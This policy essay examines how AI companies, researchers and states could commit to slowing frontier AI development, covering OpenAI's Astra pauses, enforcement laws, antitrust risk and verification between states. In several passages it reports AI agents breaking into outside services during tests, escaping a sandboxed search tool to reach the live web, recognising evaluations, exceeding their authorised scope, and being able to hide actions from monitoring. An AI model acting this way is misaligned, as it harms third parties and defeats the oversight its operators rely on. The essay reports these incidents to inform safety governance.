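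| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in, early results from Astra, and rapid research progress | Two weeks | Mostly discretion |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | Mostly discretion |
| OpenAI stops work on Astra that falls short of new security controls | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | From 7 August, with much of the work still paused on 18 August | The Preparedness Framework |
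| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Discretion |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | Until 1 October | Discretion |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | Apparently discretion |

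OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a promise made in advance can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It cited its Preparedness Framework and paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls.

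OpenAI acted quickly, slowing progress on Astra before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Confirmation came three and a half weeks later, on 1 September. A company that wanted to avoid the duty could have kept testing at full speed during that time. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time that a frontier company committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over hacking risks.

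However, the duty was lighter than the word "halt" suggests. Work on Astra that met the new controls could go on. OpenAI also judged its own release condition. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared on the same day that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The supporting tests looked strong:

- OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
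- When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first result is less reassuring because Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The second means that about one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, though OpenAI has other filters behind it. No outside body had to accept either result before OpenAI began the release two days later.

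The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error by rewarding success, is harder to attribute to a promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons for slowing down: evidence about Astra's hacking ability, rapid progress in the company's research, and the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. Only the first corresponds to a threshold in the framework. On X, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment, which leaves OpenAI alone to decide when the promise applies.

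OpenAI reports that slowing down caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. It accepted this without a contract forcing it to, which counts against the view that no company will ever slow down alone. But the pauses were short and came just after a public security failure, so they don't tell us much about whether OpenAI would stop for a year because its research had become too automated.

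The new monitoring also includes a small conditional commitment. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule therefore has a trigger, a deadline and a default of pausing. Anthropic has built a similar tool, according to Fortune (2026). Companies evidently can write such rules when a false alarm would interrupt a task rather than delay a model.

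Anthropic's pause had similar causes. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In February it had withdrawn its general pledge to pause, so it appears to have decided this case on its merits. If the pledge had still been in force, someone would have had to decide whether a badly configured test meant that safeguards had fallen behind capabilities.

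### A second pause at OpenAI, and what followed

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it wrote code to query other search engines, and later found a gap in the filtering that let it reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had verified that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for others.

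This pause had a written condition for ending it, and OpenAI seems to have taken the condition seriously. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, at most eleven days after the pause began, but it didn't resume training the model that had escaped.

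The public learned this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, had published their own review of OpenAI's systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

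After the pause ended, OpenAI kept one restriction. It trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction sets no limit on how capable OpenAI can make the models.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been a separate decision. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (28 September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern a model's capabilities, but this problem was with the model's behaviour. A commitment triggered only by capabilities would not have covered the problem, which OpenAI acted on at its own discretion.

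In May, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a companion document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, eleven days after relying on the Preparedness Framework to slow Astra down, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Who applies the framework is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

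Companies could strengthen the promise to slow down by making slowing the default unless a training run is cleared. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would apply the default to a large part of frontier training, and nobody would first have to establish that a trigger had been met. But OpenAI describes its guidelines as early and expects them to change, and it calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, an aspiration. If a company both writes and approves its own safety case, the new default will restrain it only as much as it wants.

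### Requests, endorsements and promises

Many people at these companies have also called publicly for a slowdown, but their statements are not commitments. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The letter only asks the US government to support work on tools for a slowdown. The signatories don't promise to use those tools or offer to slow down in the meantime.

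The letter's explanation is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comments that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, writes that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Several of the people asking for help set their companies' research plans, so the letter is good evidence that they see the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, though it is weak evidence of what they would do if the government did nothing.

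Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had signed agreements with evaluators by mid-November, although OpenAI's terms fell short of Anthropic's.

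The other responses were endorsements. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours Musk had posted that "Dario is right", Altman had agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these statements specified a model that a company would delay or a level of ability at which it would stop. Altman did say that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision had a cost, but it did not limit what OpenAI could train.

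Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. This applies the reasoning of Anthropic's version 3.0 to whole countries. As in version 3.0, the permitted slowdown shrinks as the race gets closer, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

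The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* came closer to a joint commitment. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other press accounts. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The controls, auditor and committee would be useful to a company that had promised to slow down, and two of them address gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. But they don't commit a company to slowing down, and one with an excellent auditor can still train its next model as fast as it can.

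On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start one voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their support for a slowdown had been a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules written to suit the companies they regulate) or an election-season manoeuvre. The challenge is a little unfair to people who believe that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone else, but it is reasonable to ask them what they would do if their competitors agreed to slow down too.

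## Making a company's promise costly to break

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because nobody outside the company had the right to enforce it. Some laws now let officials enforce parts of what developers promise, and private arrangements could go further. But companies that make binding agreements with one another risk breaking a different law.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

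Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with over 10²⁶ operations. If Northmoor put its promise to stop training in that framework and then kept training, the state could fine it. The framework must also cover dangers from models used only inside the company, where automated research would happen first.

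New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Illinois' SB 315 also starts from a developer's own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

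| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Can the company change its framework first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes, but signatories of the code must tell the EU's AI Office and explain why |

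The state fines are tiny relative to a leading developer's revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million about every 24 minutes. California would have to prove 2,000 violations for its fines to match Northmoor's $2 billion deposit. A court would also have to decide whether a six-month training run counted as one violation or many.

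The maximum European fine is much larger. For a large developer, it is eleven days' revenue, or almost $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it. However, the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to one that Northmoor uses only for its own research.

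The main weakness is that a company can change its promise before breaking it, and a bigger fine wouldn't fix that. In California, Northmoor could delete its duty to stop just before reaching the trigger and publish its reasons afterwards. It could also leave the duty out of the binding document from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for legal compliance alongside their better-known voluntary policies. A law could close the first gap by requiring a year's delay before any weakening of a framework takes effect. By then, the company would probably have reached the trigger under the old terms. The second gap is harder to close, because a law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

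Even when a company leaves its promise unchanged, people can disagree about what it requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about how to read the framework. Only the attorney general can seek the fine, so the group could not enforce the law itself.

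Customers who relied on a company's promise to slow down might sue if the company broke it, but they would struggle to show what they had lost. They might model their claim on a case in California, where a federal judge has let two subscribers sue Anthropic for deceptive advertising and breach of contract, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The subscribers say that plans advertised as offering five or 20 times more usage did not raise weekly caps by as much. The judge found that the company's disclosures were too far from its main sales pages to justify dismissing the case.

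Public promises could also affect what courts expect of a careful company, as Schildkraut (2026) suggests in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*. If an AI system hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could point to safeguards the developer promised but didn't provide. This helps only after the harm has happened, and only if the victim can trace the harm to the broken promise.

### Contracts, deposits, charters and suppliers

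Private arrangements can put more money at stake than the state laws do, and they can stop a company from changing its promise without anyone else's consent, but most exist only as ideas.

| Device | What the company could lose | Who could enforce it | Can the company rewrite it? | Has anyone used it for a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between developers | Damages, or a court order to stop | The other developer | Only with the other's consent | No, an idea only |
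| Money in escrow | The deposit | The bank holding it, after a ruling | Only if the deposit's terms allow it | No, an idea only |
| Board or charter rule | Control over the decision | Directors, and some shareholders | Yes, with enough votes | Partly: some boards can block a release |
| Cloud or chip supplier's terms | Computing power | The supplier | Only with the supplier's consent | No, an idea only |

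If Northmoor and Southgate signed a contract to slow down at the trigger, each could sue the other for breaking it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant purely as punishment, so the damages Northmoor would owe for breaking the contract would have to be tied to a reasonable estimate of Southgate's loss. That loss might be small, because a slowdown is mostly meant to protect people outside the contract. The two companies could also agree to cancel the contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI clause. Canceling would be harder if the contract named a safety foundation as a beneficiary, with its own right to sue and a veto over changes.

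In escrow, a neutral party holds the money until a stated event, so nobody has to collect it from an unwilling company. A close equivalent is the bond that a 1977 federal law requires American coal mine operators to post before they start digging. The regulator can spend the money on restoring the land if the operator doesn't. An AI company's deposit would cost it less than the amount set aside. If Northmoor's bank pays 4% and the company could earn 10% elsewhere, keeping $2 billion in escrow costs it $120 million a year. But like any fixed penalty, the deposit may become too small to deter the company as the rewards of racing grow.

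Boards already have some relevant powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its safety and security committee could halt a model's release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee doesn't have to use this power, and stopping a release doesn't stop training. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the directors, but its original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without its consent.

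A company could go further by writing the duty to slow down into its charter and giving an outside body a special share, so that the charter could not be amended without that body's approval. Directors would still need employees to follow their orders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A board that ordered an expensive slowdown could face a similar revolt, particularly if employees owned a lot of shares.

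Suppliers could have more leverage, because a company can't train a model without computing power. Northmoor's cloud provider could reserve the right to cut it off if the determination body found a breach. But the provider would lose one of its best customers by enforcing this term, and it might also own part of Northmoor. It also couldn't cut off chips that Northmoor owned, and if Northmoor split its work evenly among three clouds, one provider could stop only a third of it.

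Supplier restrictions can also lead to lawsuits. ChatGPT users have accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud (Dreid, 2026, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. The alleged restriction was commercial and unrelated to safety.

### Why a joint promise may be illegal

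Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does.

A slowdown fits this test badly because its main benefit is safety, which isn't a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defense because it treated competition itself as the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument.

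Lawyers distinguish between companies working together on safety and agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful for companies to test safety jointly and share information about threats, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). The firm thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation, since an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also warns that courts could treat such pacts as restrictions on output.

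In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also hoped the leading companies could agree to limit the rate of AI progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A waiver for conversations might not cover such limits. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

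The response to the request for an antitrust exemption was mostly hostile. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who suspects that combining regulation with an exemption would shield the leading companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

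Kanter's point doesn't settle whether companies may agree on pace, including whether one may promise a rival that it will stop training. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has pointed to a 2014 policy on cybersecurity as a possible model. That policy reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about output, capabilities or release dates.

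Guidance would help, and most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred it to an exemption. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. But such a letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

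The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits private antitrust lawsuits against registered joint research ventures. Courts must judge the ventures under the rule of reason and cannot award triple damages against them. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown agreement would.

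### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they claim the companies agreed to slow improvements to competing products. They are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

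*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

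This looks like weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. The executives endorsed an idea without naming a model they would delay, and working together for several weeks could have meant sharing safety research. But the complaint shows how a reciprocal clause could get companies into legal trouble. If Northmoor and Southgate each announce that they will slow down when the other does, a plaintiff can describe the two announcements as an offer and an acceptance.

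According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. On their view, that kind of slowdown is lawful, but it is also the kind that companies have the least reason to choose.

The possible damages for keeping an illegal joint promise are also much larger than the state fines for breaking a promise. As an invented example, suppose a slowdown makes a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for six months. The subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million. California could fine a company at most $1 million for a single breach of its own framework.

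SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

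Meanwhile, all four defendants have signed the White House Accord. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve, according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. This gives the companies an official reason to meet, and the Justice Department would find it awkward to challenge meetings that the president had asked for. But the Accord gives the companies no immunity, and its provision on meetings concerns standards, so an agreement on pace reached at one of them would carry much the same legal risk as it would without the Accord.

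Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. A government could also order every developer to slow down, and then the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another. US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for such a rule, as in the July letter. The plaintiffs nevertheless cite that letter as an early sign of coordination.

### A pledge by researchers instead of companies

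*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, proposes a commitment by individual researchers instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months once at least N employees at each frontier laboratory had made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research. The suggested laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

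Suppose there are only three laboratories, N is 50 and K is three.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 20 | 5 | Nobody stops |
| June | 120 | 80 | 49 | Nobody stops |
| The next signature | 120 | 80 | 50 | 250 people stop for three months |

By June, 249 people have signed, and all are still working. One more signature at laboratory C would activate the pledge for everyone. Like a reciprocal clause between companies, this rule protects each laboratory's staff from stopping work while a rival's staff continue. It also lets the most reluctant laboratory block the rest. If each laboratory had an independent 80% chance of reaching N signatures, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese laboratories would raise the chance to 33%, but their researchers would then keep working.

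The same N is also a heavier burden for a company with a smaller research staff. Fifty people are a tenth of a staff of 500 but a hundredth of a staff of 5,000, so a percentage would spread the burden more evenly.

One obstacle is that researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford three months without pay even if they kept them. US labour law protects many employees who stop work together over their own pay or conditions, but it is less clear whether the law protects a protest about what the company builds. The mildest version of the pledge could be the riskiest legally, because the law generally doesn't protect employees who turn up and refuse part of their work.

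Foreign researchers would risk more. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual US permit for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If Northmoor dismissed them on the first day of a three-month stoppage, the 60 days would run out before the stoppage ended. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

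Secrecy is meant to protect signatories until enough people have signed. A website would check that signatories worked where they claimed, keep their names confidential, and publish only the number from each laboratory, without naming the laboratory. If the condition was met, it would publish the signatories' names. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. OpenAI's dismissals in October gave researchers more reason to worry about being found out.

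An employer could also use the trigger to expose signatories. In June, a manager at C could ask one loyal employee to sign, and the website would then publish the names of 249 colleagues who had signed sincerely. A delay in which signatories could confirm or withdraw before publication would reduce this danger, but sincere signatories could also use it to back out.

Nobody could force the signatories to stop work once their names were public. Researchers might lose their careers by leaving, but would lose only their colleagues' respect by staying. The pledge is also still a proposal, and its author wants to survey researchers first and can't run the project. Even so, a public count would show better than an open letter how many researchers would give something up for a slowdown.

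The pledge would have the most force while laboratories still depend on their researchers. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a walkout by 250 people might barely slow it. In August, agents at OpenAI were already supplying 3.1 workdays for every human workday. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress might come to depend more on computing power and data than on staff, and the proposal's author agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect.

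## Commitments between states

A government can order every developer on its territory to slow down, but not developers in a rival state. Two states that want to slow down together face the same temptation to race as two companies, and each knows much less about what the other is doing than companies know about each other.

### MacAskill's convention

Will MacAskill's plan for an intelligence explosion convention, published by Forethought, starts with a promise by one state and invites others to join. He describes it as work in progress that he doesn't currently plan to take further. It would work like this:

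1. A set of benchmarks guides a panel of leading experts. The benchmarks could include AI tests, investment in AI and economic indicators.
2. The panel decides whether AI has crossed the threshold. It can depart from the benchmarks.
3. The United States pauses frontier development for one month, as it promised in advance, and calls a convention.
4. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggression, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
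5. The delegates draft treaties on problems that have little or no regulation. Besides AI development itself, these include new weapons, claims to resources in space, and how to protect democracy once governments can automate their armies and police.

The threshold has to come before there is a serious risk of AI takeover, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer pressure it. It also has to come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and for AI to help substantially with the negotiations.

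A month is very short for this agenda. The conference that wrote the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, working from a draft the major powers had prepared the year before. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over a decade. MacAskill expects that planning a convention would encourage people to do much of the drafting beforehand, and the delegates could extend the pause. He also expects the United States to have the final say, much as it did over the Charter.

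MacAskill argues that the leading country has reason to pause because doing so makes it less likely that other countries will steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack it first. Political leaders may also be uneasy about an intelligence explosion in which they could lose their own positions. By pausing, the United States would give up only a little of a very large gain.

MacAskill concedes more on timing. If AI went from the threshold to far beyond human ability within weeks, the convention would meet too late, though the pause itself could begin as soon as the panel ruled. If the leader is only a few months ahead, it might not be willing to lose a month. MacAskill's best guess is that the lead will be longer than the pause, but he accepts that the plan could fail for this reason. Rivals would also have an extra month to steal model weights, though he thinks they would gain more by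 joining the convention.

MacAskill's reply is weakest on enforcement. The United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore any treaty it had signed. He suggests that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could move further development into an international project. Keeping its word would depend on goodwill, and the international project would have to be in place before the United States stopped needing anyone's consent.

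Another objection, from a reader of the proposal, is that countries that don't believe in an intelligence explosion might promise large concessions because they never expect to make them. Signatures would then be easy to collect but would poorly predict which countries would pause.

MacAskill considers regulating each issue immediately the most compelling alternative to the convention. He prefers the convention because negotiators would know more by then and more governments would take the problem seriously.

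### How long the United States could wait

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave China with less to copy.

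Together, the two estimates imply how fast China could advance alone. If the American lead is four months and China would take 12 months to cover that ground, China would be moving at a third of the American pace. If the lead is eight months, it would be moving at two thirds. A one-month pause would shorten the American lead by between ten days and three weeks, and a six-month pause would halve it.

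These are rough judgements about 2026, and the lead could be different when the trigger comes. China could also erase the lead by stealing the newest American model. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so racing ahead might give China the same abilities soon afterwards. A slowdown that left time to improve security could even lengthen the lead at the level of ability where it matters most.

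The project would therefore let the United States start slowing down alone and speed up again if China was about to overtake it. The project thinks this could gain at most about a year, while an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades. But the two governments would have to agree on auditors. If nobody had prepared, each might also have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because there would be no less drastic way to check what the chips were doing.

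### What changes when a state makes the promise

Northmoor can lose a deposit because a court can make the bank pay. But the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. If one of them broke a promise to slow down, the other would have to impose the penalty itself, for example by restricting trade or resuming its own development.

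A new government may also abandon an agreement its predecessor made. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after his predecessor had made it. His current term ends in January 2029, possibly before the trigger comes, so his successor might have to carry out a promise he made now. His assurance to Xi Jinping in November that there would never be a problem applied only "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

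Many Chinese experts expect American hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not before, according to an essay summarised in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*. Beijing therefore wants practical results that a later American government might choose to keep.

A new president is more likely to stay in a slowdown agreement if it gives the United States something it would lose by leaving, such as inspectors in Chinese data centres. A treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate would be harder to make than a presidential promise, and it might not last longer, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

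### Making restraint believable

A rival also has to believe that the leader won't use its AI to dominate everyone after the pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. The paper is about restraint in using powerful AI, which doesn't require a pause in building it, but a slowdown agreement raises many of the same difficulties.

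A country may break its commitment to another for two reasons. First, power shifts, so a penalty can become too small to deter a country, just as it can for a company. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and because power changes the people who hold it. A rival might trust the present American government completely and still fear what it will become.

Patell and Guest sort the ways of showing good faith by when the cost falls and whether good behaviour avoids it.

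| Signal | When the cost falls | Does keeping the promise avoid the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | Now | The state gets some or all of it back | Assets in escrow |

Sunk costs are a poor way to reassure a rival, and instalment costs have the same defect. Suppose a rival will attack unless the United States reassures it, and that avoiding the attack is worth 50 to any American government. An aggressive government also expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals later. If a gesture of goodwill costs 40, both kinds of government will make it, so the rival learns nothing. If it costs 60, only the aggressive government will make it.

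A penalty of 120 for trying to dominate others would work better. A restrained government would never incur it, and an aggressive one would lose more than it gained. But if AI raised the prize from 100 to 1,000, the penalty would be far too small to deter an aggressive one. Reputational damage might not make up the difference, since American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to.

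Escrow relies on neither. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while moving against its rival, which is harder than doing only one.

The same arrangement could secure a slowdown, with the host switching off the chips if the United States resumed training early. But American policy is moving away from such arrangements. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

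Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would make domination impossible, such as AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that no secret system lacked the guarantee.

They are more hopeful about combining ordinary measures, such as regular diplomacy and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. None of these would convince a rival that was sure the United States would gain overwhelming power and abuse it. But a real rival would be unsure that either would happen, and might need only enough reassurance to decide against a war.

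This is an argument for an early trigger for a slowdown. While neither side has an overwhelming advantage, each can still punish the other for cheating, and the gains from getting ahead don't yet far outweigh the penalties.

### What one state can check in another

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that any cheating would have a government's resources behind it. The first three rows below draw on their work, and the last two extend it to triggers based on automated research.

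| What has to be checked | How another state could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a country has, and where | Inspectors count them and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Whether a data centre is carrying out a large training run | Audited logs, repeating a sample of the work, slow connections between groups of chips | Runs spread over many small sites |
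| How capable a model is | Agreed tests on secure hardware | The country may submit a weaker model |
| How much of the research AI does | Staff interviews and internal records | Inspectors would have to read the most secret files |
| Whether progress has doubled in speed | Repeated tests of unreleased models | All of the above, plus a dispute over the baseline |

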